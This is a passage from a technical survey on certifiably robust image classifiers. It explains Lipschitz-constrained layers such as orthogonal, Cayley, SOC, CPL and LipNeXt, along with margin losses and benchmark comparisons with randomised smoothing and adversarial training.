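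The Lipschitz constant can be hard to compute even for restricted networks. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within about 4.5% of the constant, even for deep ReLU networks whose input is a single number. For networks that only add up ReLUs of linear functions, deciding whether the ℓ2 constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026, *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*).

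A certificate needs only a valid upper bound, which can still be computed, but no efficient method can guarantee a tight bound for every network. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing layers whose Lipschitz constants are known in advance.

### Certificates without a Lipschitz constant

Formal verification works on a network that is already trained, but it checks only one input and one perturbation size at a time. A program writes the network and the allowed perturbations as a system of constraints, then uses a solver to check whether any allowed perturbation changes the predicted class. Each ReLU that could be either on or off splits the problem into two cases, and solving the problem exactly is NP-complete. Faster verifiers replace the exact constraints with looser ones. For example, if the value entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 2, the verifier may allow any point in the triangle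 with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), where the first coordinate is the ReLU's input and the second its output. If the predicted class can't change under the looser constraints, it can't change in the real network. Otherwise, the verifier may return "unknown".

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. In the standard ℓ2 version, if the winning class has a probability p above one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64, and 99% certifies 1.16. This certificate relies on a Lipschitz bound, because averaging over the noise makes Φ⁻¹(p) change by at most 1/σ per unit of change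 in the input, whatever the original network. But the program can only estimate p from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and reducing that chance takes more runs of the network. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which may be less accurate than the original if the noise hides useful detail.

Adversarial training often makes a network much harder to attack, but it provides no certificate. At each training step, an attack such as PGD searches for a harmful perturbation of each example, and the network learns from the altered examples. The attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the training loss can underestimate the worst-case loss and doesn't prove robustness for any input. Without a separate method such as verification, developers can measure the network's robustness only by attacking it.

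## How are networks with a known Lipschitz constant built?

By the composition rule, a network made entirely of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz at any depth. Its certified ℓ2 radius is then at least the margin divided by √2, with no separate Lipschitz bound to compute. ReLU is already 1-Lipschitz, so the main task is to control the weight matrices. Brau and colleagues group the methods by where they impose the limit. Some add a penalty to the loss, some build the layer from a formula that always gives a matrix within the limit, and some use an optimiser that keeps the matrix within the limit at every step.

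### Dividing by the largest singular value

Spectral normalisation, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces a weight matrix W with W/‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value. Multiplying a vector by W lengthens it by at most a factor of ‖W‖, so multiplying by W/‖W‖ never lengthens it, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. The division is part of the layer, so backpropagation differentiates through it. The weight projection of Gouk and colleagues instead corrects the stored weights after each training step.

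If the matrix W has rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 1), then WᵀW has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The eigenvalues of WᵀW are 1.8 and 0.2, so the singular values of W are √1.8 ≈ 1.34 and √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Dividing W by √1.8 gives a matrix with rows (0.447, 0) and (0.596, 0.745) and singular values 1 and ⅓.

For large matrices, programs usually estimate ‖W‖ with the power method, which multiplies a vector alternately by W and Wᵀ and rescales it each time. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Starting from (1, 0), the estimates for the example are 1, 1.334 and 1.3416, the last of which matches the true value to four decimal places. Because the estimates approach the true value from below, stopping early can understate the layer's constant. A program that stopped at the first estimate would treat the layer as 1-Lipschitz when its constant is 1.34. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021),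 in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, run only one step per training update, because the weights change slowly, but run 100 steps before certification. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration as an alternative, which approaches ‖W‖ from above and so never overstates a certificate.

### How contraction wastes the guarantee

Spectral normalisation limits only the largest singular value. In the example, the normalised layer still shrinks changes in one direction to a third of their length, and it does the same to gradients during backpropagation. This shrinkage compounds across layers. ReLU makes it worse because it zeroes the gradient of every inactive neuron. If ReLU removes half of the gradient's squared length at each layer, about 0.1% of its length remains after twenty layers.

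When a network's scores change more slowly than its proven bound allows, training is slow and the certificates are smaller. For example, if the scores never change faster than 0.1 per unit of input, the margin formula still divides by the proven bound of 1, and the margins are ten times smaller than the bound would allow.

A normalised ReLU network cannot represent some simple 1-Lipschitz functions, whatever weights it learns. One example is |x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. It is usually built as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both weight matrices then have norm √2, and normalising them leaves |x|/2. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) proves that adding layers does not help. The proof covers networks in which every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and every activation function acts on one number at a time, never decreases, and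 has a slope of at most 1. If such a network has a single output whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. This is because no layer can lengthen the gradient, so every layer has to preserve its length. ReLU does so only if every neuron that affects the output has a positive input, and ReLU returns positive inputs unchanged, so the network remains linear.

To remedy this, the same paper combines weight matrices whose singular values all equal 1 with activations that preserve the length of a gradient.

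### Orthogonal weights by penalty

A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal. It satisfies WᵀW = I and preserves every length. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, push weights towards this condition by penalising the squared entries of WᵀW − I. In practice, each training step ends with an extra update,

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

which changes every singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²). Values below 1 rise and values slightly above 1 fall. But the update competes with the gradient of the main loss, so nothing guarantees that the matrix is orthogonal, or even that its norm is at most 1, when training stops. A typical β is 0.0003. At that rate, and with no opposing gradient, raising a singular value from ⅓ to 0.99 would take about 10,000 updates. Anil and colleagues saw weights that were far from orthogonal in their own Parseval networks, although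 the penalty still had a useful regularising effect.

### Orthogonal weights by formula

With β = ½, the Parseval update becomes one step of an algorithm that Åke Björck and Clazett Bowie published in 1971. Anil and colleagues put this algorithm inside the layer. Each forward pass starts from the stored matrix, scaled so that no singular value exceeds 1, and repeats

A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA))

The step does not change the singular vectors, and it changes each singular value from σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. This expression rises from 0 to 1 as σ goes from 0 to 1, so no singular value exceeds 1. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz after any number of steps, and stopping early only makes the gradient somewhat smaller.

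For the normalised example, the first step gives the rows (0.547, −0.099) and (0.563, 0.778). The larger singular value stays at 1, while the smaller one rises from 0.333 through 0.481, 0.666, 0.852 and 0.969 to 0.9985 in five steps. The limit is the orthogonal matrix closest to the original, a rotation by about 27° with rows (0.894, −0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). Anil and colleagues found that two or three steps per forward pass were enough during training, with 15 or more at the end.

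The Cayley transform reaches an orthogonal matrix in one calculation. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning one with Aᵀ = −A, which a program can get from any square matrix as W − Wᵀ. Then

Q = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)

To see that Q preserves length, let y = Qx. Multiplying by I − A and rearranging gives y − x = A(y + x). For a skew-symmetric A, the inner product ⟨Az, z⟩ is zero for every z, because it equals its own negative. Taking the inner product of both sides with y + x gives ‖y‖² − ‖x‖² = 0. The same fact shows that I − A is invertible, since Az = z would imply ‖z‖² = ⟨Az, z⟩ = 0, so z = 0.

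Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) instead uses the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. Its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse, so it is orthogonal. Meunier and colleagues relate SOC to the Cayley method through the equation du/ds = Au, under which the length of the vector u never changes. The exponential solves this equation exactly, and the Cayley transform comes from a standard approximate step.

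Other formulas orthogonalise the columns one after another (the Cholesky method) or find the closest orthogonal matrix directly (LOT). The table applies several of them to the original W:

| Method | First row | Second row | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | (0.45, 0) | (0.60, 0.75) | 1 and 0.33 |
| Björck or LOT | (0.89, −0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) | 1 and 1 |
| Cholesky | (0.60, −0.80) | (0.80, 0.60) | 1 and 1 |
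| Cayley, from W − Wᵀ | (0.22, −0.98) | (0.98, 0.22) | 1 and 1 |
| SOC, from W − Wᵀ | (0.70, −0.72) | (0.72, 0.70) | 1 and 1 |

The matrices that Cayley and SOC produce are far from W. This is harmless because the network applies only the resulting matrix to the data, and training adjusts W to make that matrix useful.

### Activations that preserve length

Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is also called MaxMin and turns (0.3, 0.8) into (0.8, 0.3). Sorting only rearranges numbers, so around almost every input it preserves the length of any small change or gradient.

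Sorting is also 1-Lipschitz between distant inputs. The inner product of two lists is largest when both are in the same order, so ⟨u, v⟩ is at most ⟨sort(u), sort(v)⟩. Sorting leaves ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ unchanged. Since ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2⟨u, v⟩, sorting cannot increase the distance between u and v.

MaxMin recovers |x| exactly using weight vectors of length 1. Multiplying x by the column (1/√2, −1/√2) and sorting the two results gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and multiplying that by the row (1/√2, −1/√2) gives |x|. Taking the absolute value of each number directly works just as well, because every slope is 1 or −1. Rotating a pair of values by 45°, taking the absolute value of one of them and rotating back gives exactly MaxMin.

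Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with limited weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not immediately extend to the ℓ2 norm. They know of no such result in either norm for functions with several outputs, such as a list of class scores.

### Layers that subtract from their input

Some layers keep their constant at 1 without an orthogonal matrix. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive many of them from one condition. Let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that, for every vector d,

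‖Wd‖² ≤ T₁d₁² + … + Tₙdₙ²

Dividing column i of W by √Tᵢ then produces a matrix that lengthens no vector. Setting every Tᵢ to ‖W‖² gives spectral normalisation. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert sets Tᵢ to the sum of absolute values in row i of WᵀW, which satisfies the condition because 2|dᵢdⱼ| ≤ dᵢ² + dⱼ². AOL needs no iteration and can scale columns by different amounts. For the earlier layer that multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.5, spectral normalisation changes these factors to 1 and 0.17, while AOL changes both to 1.

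The same condition also covers a residual layer, which adds a correction to its input:

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Meunier and colleagues introduced the version with Tᵢ = ‖W‖² as the convex potential layer (CPL), because it takes a downhill step on a convex function. To prove that h is 1-Lipschitz, let d be the difference between two inputs, v = Wᵀd, and e the resulting difference between the ReLU outputs. Expanding the square gives

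‖d − 2WT⁻¹e‖² = ‖d‖² − 4Σ eᵢvᵢ/Tᵢ + 4‖WT⁻¹e‖²

By the condition on T, the last term is at most 4Σ eᵢ²/Tᵢ. The right-hand side is therefore at most

‖d‖² − 4Σ eᵢ(vᵢ − eᵢ)/Tᵢ

ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so eᵢ(vᵢ − eᵢ) is never negative, and the total is at most ‖d‖².

With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which is −|x|. The theorem that rules out |x| for ordinary normalised ReLU networks does not apply because the input also bypasses the ReLU. When a neuron is off, its input passes through unchanged, so gradients do not vanish over many layers. Meunier and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,000 such layers without the usual stabilising techniques, although the extra depth did not improve accuracy.

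Araujo and colleagues' own version, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), multiplies each term in AOL's row sum by qⱼ/qᵢ, where the q's are positive numbers that the network learns. The condition still holds, and T can fit W more closely. But their original code added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ to avoid dividing by zero, which made T slightly too small, so the proof no longer applied. The error is large when qᵢ is tiny. For example, if a layer has one neuron and q is 10⁻⁶, T is half what it should be, and the layer can triple the size of a change in its input. After the correction, their largest network's certified accuracy at a radius of 1 fell from 27.3% to about 21% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

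Sandwich layers, by Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester, place the activation between two weight matrices and derive both from a single, larger Cayley transform.

### Why convolutions are harder

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position of the image. A convolution can be written as an ordinary matrix, but for a 32 by 32 image with 64 channels (numbers per pixel), that matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, which makes it far too large to orthogonalise at every training step.

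A convolution can amplify its input even when its kernel is normalised to length 1, because the windows overlap and each input value contributes to several outputs. In one dimension, the kernel (0.707, 0.707) turns a constant signal of 1 into a constant signal of 1.41. Cisse and colleagues bound this effect by √w for a kernel of width w and divide by that factor. This is safe but can shrink the signal needlessly. For example, the kernel (0, 1, 0) copies its input, and dividing by √3 would cut every value to 58%.

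The Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves and preserves length up to a fixed scaling, gives an exact answer. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution acts on each frequency separately. With a single channel, it multiplies each wave by a number. For example, the kernel (0.707, 0.707) multiplies the constant wave by 1.41 and the most rapidly alternating one by 0. With 64 channels, each frequency has its own 64 by 64 matrix of complex numbers, and the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all these matrices have norm at most 1. Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter applied the Cayley transform to each matrix. For the image above, this takes 1,024 small matrix inversions, about a million times less computation than inverting the full matrix.

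The method still needs a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training, because its kernels are as large as the image. SOC uses ordinary convolutions instead. It sums the exponential series by applying the same kernel repeatedly, which takes 6 to 12 convolutions per layer by Araujo and colleagues' count. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects such layers in a software library that supports common variants, such as convolutions that skip positions.

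### Replacing convolutions with shifts

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They start by asking which single-channel kernels preserve length exactly. For a kernel (a, b), the squared gain at frequency ω is a² + b² + 2ab cos ω. This equals 1 at every frequency only if one of a and b is 0 and the other is 1 or −1, so the convolution can only shift the image by a fixed amount and possibly flip its sign.

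Hu and colleagues state this result for kernels of any size, but it holds only when the kernel is small relative to the image. For example, on a three-pixel strip that wraps around, the kernel (⅓, −⅔, −⅔) also preserves length. One step of their proof assumes that all nonzero weights are equal, which is false for this kernel. The exception does not affect their network, which uses only shifts.

A LipNeXt block works as follows:

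1. Add a learned number to each pixel position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move a sixteenth of the channels one pixel left, and the same share right, up and down.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, then apply another orthogonal matrix and add a constant.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Steps 1 to 4 preserve all distances, and step 5 never increases one. Each block passes information between neighbouring pixels, so a deep stack of blocks can combine information from distant parts of the image. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 85.0% accuracy with these shifts, 62.2% with no shifts and 79.0% with every channel shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel loses information about where a feature came from.

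### Training without leaving the orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt stores its weights as orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser to keep them orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would not. Suppose W is the identity, the gradient G has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), and the step size η is 0.1. The ordinary step gives the rows (0.9, −0.2) and (0, 0.7), which is no longer orthogonal. The manifold step keeps only the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG and uses it to rotate W:

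W ← W exp(−ηS), where S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW)

Here S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the new W is a rotation by 0.1 radians. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the layer stays 1-Lipschitz throughout training. The forward pass uses W directly, with no normalisation or inversion.

Exact exponentials take a lot of computation, so Hu and colleagues use between two and four terms of the series after I, depending on the size of the step. With two terms, a rotation by a small angle t also lengthens vectors by a factor of about 1 + t⁴/8. At the largest angle for which a 2 by 2 matrix would get two terms, 10,000 steps could lengthen a vector by about 0.2%. The program therefore replaces each W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the training data.

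The optimiser also uses an adapted form of Lookahead, a stabilising technique that periodically moves the weights halfway back to an earlier version. Averaging two orthogonal matrices entry by entry can shrink vectors (the average of the identity and a quarter turn shortens every vector by 29%), so the optimiser averages the rotations instead. Removing either safeguard lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point at the smallest radius.

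The method suits square matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts directly on convolution kernels, which is why LipNeXt needs its shifts. They also warn that LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so whether its constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the process.

### Attention

Transformers use attention, which replaces each token (a list of numbers representing a word fragment or image patch) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weight of token j in token i's average is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of two vectors, one a learned linear function of token i and the other a learned linear function of token j.

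A dot-product self-attention layer has no global Lipschitz constant, because the tokens determine the weights by which the layer multiplies them. If the tokens are the numbers 0, s and −s, and all the learned matrices equal 1, the output for the first token is 0 because all three tokens get equal weight. Raising the first token to a small value δ shifts weight from −s towards s, and the output becomes about (1 + 2s²)δ/3. The change in the output is then about 67 times the change in the input for s = 10, and 6,667 times for s = 100. Limiting the size of the learned matrices does not prevent this, since all of them are already 1.

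A finite constant therefore requires a limit on the tokens or a different formula. Hyunjik Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance. According to Luo and colleagues, the bound for this version depends on the number of tokens but not on their size. LipsFormer, a transformer by Xianbiao Qi and colleagues, compares only the directions of the vectors. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides each token by the spread of its values and so greatly amplifies changes when the spread is close to zero. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) treats attention as a gradient step, much like CPL, and shows that it is 1-Lipschitz in each token if the step is small enough. The permitted step size depends on the range of inputs, so every layer needs its own limit.

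Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz attention more useful for stable training than for certification.

### Training for wide margins

A useful robustness certificate needs both a small Lipschitz constant and a wide margin between the top two class scores. A 1-Lipschitz network that scores all classes nearly equally can certify only a very small radius around each image. A wide margin doesn't guarantee robustness either if the scores can change quickly. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24.

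The simplest loss for widening margins is the hinge loss. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a target radius ε, it is

max(0, √2·ε − margin)

with the margin measured from the correct class, so that it is negative when the prediction is wrong. The loss is zero once the network certifies the correct answer at radius ε.

Most designs instead modify cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which converts scores into probabilities and falls as the correct class becomes more probable. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot lower this loss by enlarging all its scores, as an ordinary network can, so Prach and Lampert divide the scores by a temperature t. With two classes and a margin of 1.4, the correct class has a probability of 80% at t = 1 and 99.6% at t = 0.25. At the lower temperature, the loss on this image is already close to zero, so training does little more to widen its margin. A higher temperature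 keeps the margin growing, which helps at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

They also subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training, which has the same effect as adding it to all the other scores, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did. Araujo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.25 and an offset of 2.12 (√2 × 1.5) to target a radius of 1.5. Meunier and colleagues varied a similar setting and found that a larger target lowered ordinary accuracy but preserved more certified accuracy at large radii.

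GloRo, by Klas Leino and colleagues, adds an "uncertain" class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·ε times the Lipschitz bound, and then trains with ordinary cross-entropy. For the cat image with scores of 3.2 and 1.8 and a bound of 1, the uncertain class scores 2.51 at ε = 0.5, so "cat" wins and the prediction is certified. At ε = 1, the uncertain class scores 3.21 and narrowly wins.

No loss can widen every margin without limit. If two images of different classes lie a distance r apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than r, because no point between them can belong to both classes. Newer losses therefore try to widen margins where it helps most. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, sets the offset for each image according to its closest competing class. The logit-annealing loss of BRONet, another 1-Lipschitz network, gives less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target,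 which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest.

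## How much certified robustness do these networks reach, and at what cost?

LipNeXt, the shift-based network from January 2026, certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm. No later 1-Lipschitz network appears to have beaten these scores. This radius is small, though, and other methods do much better at larger ones.

### How small the radii are

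Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only 36/√3,072, or about 0.65 of a level. A file cannot store a fraction of a level, but the attacker could still change 1,296 of the values by one level each.

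| Radius | As a decimal | Levels per value, CIFAR-10 | Levels per value, ImageNet (224 by 224 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 72/255 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| 108/255 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.66 |

A person would not notice any of these evenly spread changes.

### LipNeXt's scores

Hu and colleagues report the following percentages. Tiny-ImageNet consists of small images in 200 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

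| Dataset | Parameters | Extra training images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
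| ImageNet | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

The best ordinary classifiers reach about 99% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, though with far more training data.

The extra images come from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Adding these images raised the certified accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network with 256 million parameters from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Doubling the network's size then added only 2.5 and 0.9 points. Without the extra images, enlarging the network improved its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy.

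In 2021, Trockman and Kolter's Cayley network certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 at 36/255 without extra images. BRONet reached 70.6% in 2025, and LipNeXt's 73.2% continues this fairly steady rise. At 108/255, a 2022 AOL network still has the highest score without extra images (49.0%), but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt leads the better version of BRONet by only half a percentage point at 36/255. BRONet certified 40.7% with extra images and 37.6% without them. LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters, but it trains efficiently for its size. One pass through the training images takes the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

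### Which layer works best

Published scores are a poor guide to how the layers compare, because the networks differ in size, training time and data. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) put seven layers into the same convolutional network and trained each for 24 hours on one A100 GPU. They tried up to four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and tuned the training settings separately for each.

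The table gives each layer's best certified accuracy at 36/255 across the sizes. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The BCOP layer builds a convolution from several small orthogonal matrices.

| Layer | Training time, compared with an ordinary convolution | Extra work per prediction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | About 3 times as long | Several more convolutions | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
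| CPL | Slightly longer | A second convolution | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | Much longer | Fourier transforms | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | Similar in small networks | A second convolution | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | Similar in small networks | None | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | Much longer | None | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | Much longer | Fourier transforms | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

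The layers also differ in memory use. Cayley and LOT store a matrix for every frequency, so they need more memory for larger images, and the largest LOT network did not fit in 80 gigabytes. Prach and colleagues favour CPL overall because it scores highly and uses few computing resources. They suggest SOC when plenty of computation is available, and AOL or BCOP when predictions have to be fast.

The choice of layer seems to matter less with more training data. BRONet's designers tested seven kinds of layer in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, adding generated images to the training data. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley, which came last on CIFAR-10 in the 24-hour test, scored 77.7%. Adding the generated images raised BRONet's score by 7.7 points, four times the gap between the best and worst layers.

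### Compared with randomised smoothing

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than Lipschitz networks do. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for this radius, which certified 22.4% of images and had an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to remove the added noise before passing the image to an existing classifier. They certified 64% of images, with an ordinary accuracy of 79%. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% could be off by about nine points, but that is much less than the 42-point gap between the two methods.

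Both scores use the same dataset, norm and radius, but the smoothing system relies on two large pretrained networks, and each of its certificates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It also needs 10,000 noisy copies of every image, while LipNeXt needs only one run of the network per image. In timings from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026), an earlier smoothing method with a diffusion model took 25.6 minutes per ImageNet image. At that rate, one machine would take almost two and a half years to certify the 50,000 images of the standard validation set.

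On CIFAR-10 the better method depends on the radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues' classifier certifies 62.8% at 0.5, and therefore at least 62.8% at 108/255, where LipNeXt certifies 55.8%. At 36/255, LipNeXt's 81.7% is higher than even the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier, 75.2%. (A smoothed classifier tuned for small radii would probably come closer.)

This comparison excludes the 78.2% at a radius of 0.5 that Emmanouilidis and colleagues report for their own method. That figure would beat both, but it is not proven, because they estimate the network's Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, which can miss steep regions. Claims of a record also depend on which methods are compared. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 as the best result among its baselines, but Hedayatnia and colleagues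 had already reported 54.6%.

### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy but no certificates. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept about 85% accuracy under strong attacks with an ℓ2 radius of 128/255. LipNeXt reaches 55.8% certified accuracy at the smaller radius of 108/255. Both networks were trained with generated images, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the 85% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while the 55.8% is a lower bound. Hu and colleagues report no attacks on LipNeXt.

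The proof method can account for much of such a gap. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares two noise-based classifiers with ordinary accuracies of 81.6% and 81.1%. At a radius of 0.05, one certifies 75.8% of images and the other 51.7%. The paper attributes the difference to a tighter certificate.

Brau and colleagues cite a better-known record, the 74% on CIFAR-10 that Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached with adversarial training. This figure isn't comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7% at an ℓ2 norm of 0.14, because it applies to ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, which can change every value by 8 levels and have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. Training Bartoldson's network took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level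 would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

### Why accuracy falls

Louis Béthune and colleagues argued in *Pay Attention to Your Loss* (2022) that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent boundaries between classes as complicated as those of ordinary networks, so limited expressiveness does not explain their lower accuracy. For any two-class classifier, one can define a score equal to the distance from the input to the nearest point of the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by some distance changes the score by at most that distance, so the score is 1-Lipschitz, and its sign gives the same class as the original classifier for every input. An ordinary network with 99% accuracy therefore has a 1-Lipschitz counterpart with 99% accuracy, although its certified radii are tiny wherever the boundary passes close to the images.

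Béthune and colleagues conclude that the loss settings, such as temperature or target margin, control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. LipNeXt's ImageNet results support this conclusion. With the same 2-billion-parameter architecture, ordinary accuracy was 57.0% when Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% for a radius of 1.

The argument shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a particular architecture can represent it or that training will find it. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Davide Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. But the proof allows networks of any size, and real ones may be too small. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, observed that the leading networks of the time tended to underfit,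 meaning that they fit even their training images poorly. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) likewise describes fitting the training data as a bigger challenge than generalising to new data.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, instead blame a shortage of data. They find that 1-Lipschitz architectures can fit the training images robustly but fail to generalise. They also prove that robust learning can require vastly more data than ordinary learning. In their example, each input has many large coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate. An arbitrary rule assigns a class to every combination of the large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny coordinate always matches the class.

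An ordinary classifier can use the tiny coordinate to classify every example correctly. An attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule for the large ones. With 22 large coordinates there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples, the number in CIFAR-10, cover at most 1.2% of them. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but one trained on these examples can do no better than chance on the remaining combinations, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average over all possible rules.

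Real images are less extreme, because similar images usually belong to the same class. But Prach and Lampert found that some directions in the CIFAR-10 data contain very little of the variation between images, yet a classifier that uses only those directions can still be quite accurate. A small perturbation can overwrite the information in those directions, so a robust classifier cannot rely on it.

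On CIFAR-10, training data now appears to be the main limit. Training on generated images raised both the ordinary and certified accuracy of LipNeXt, which changing the loss settings usually does not do. Larger networks trained without generated images overfitted. Based on Prach and Lampert's measurements, Brau and colleagues give a rough rule that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

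Larger networks also seem to reach higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. When Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, its certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% without levelling off. Adding layers stopped helping at a depth of about 64.

### Limits in the ℓ∞ norm

An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about four times 108/255 to cover all ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image.

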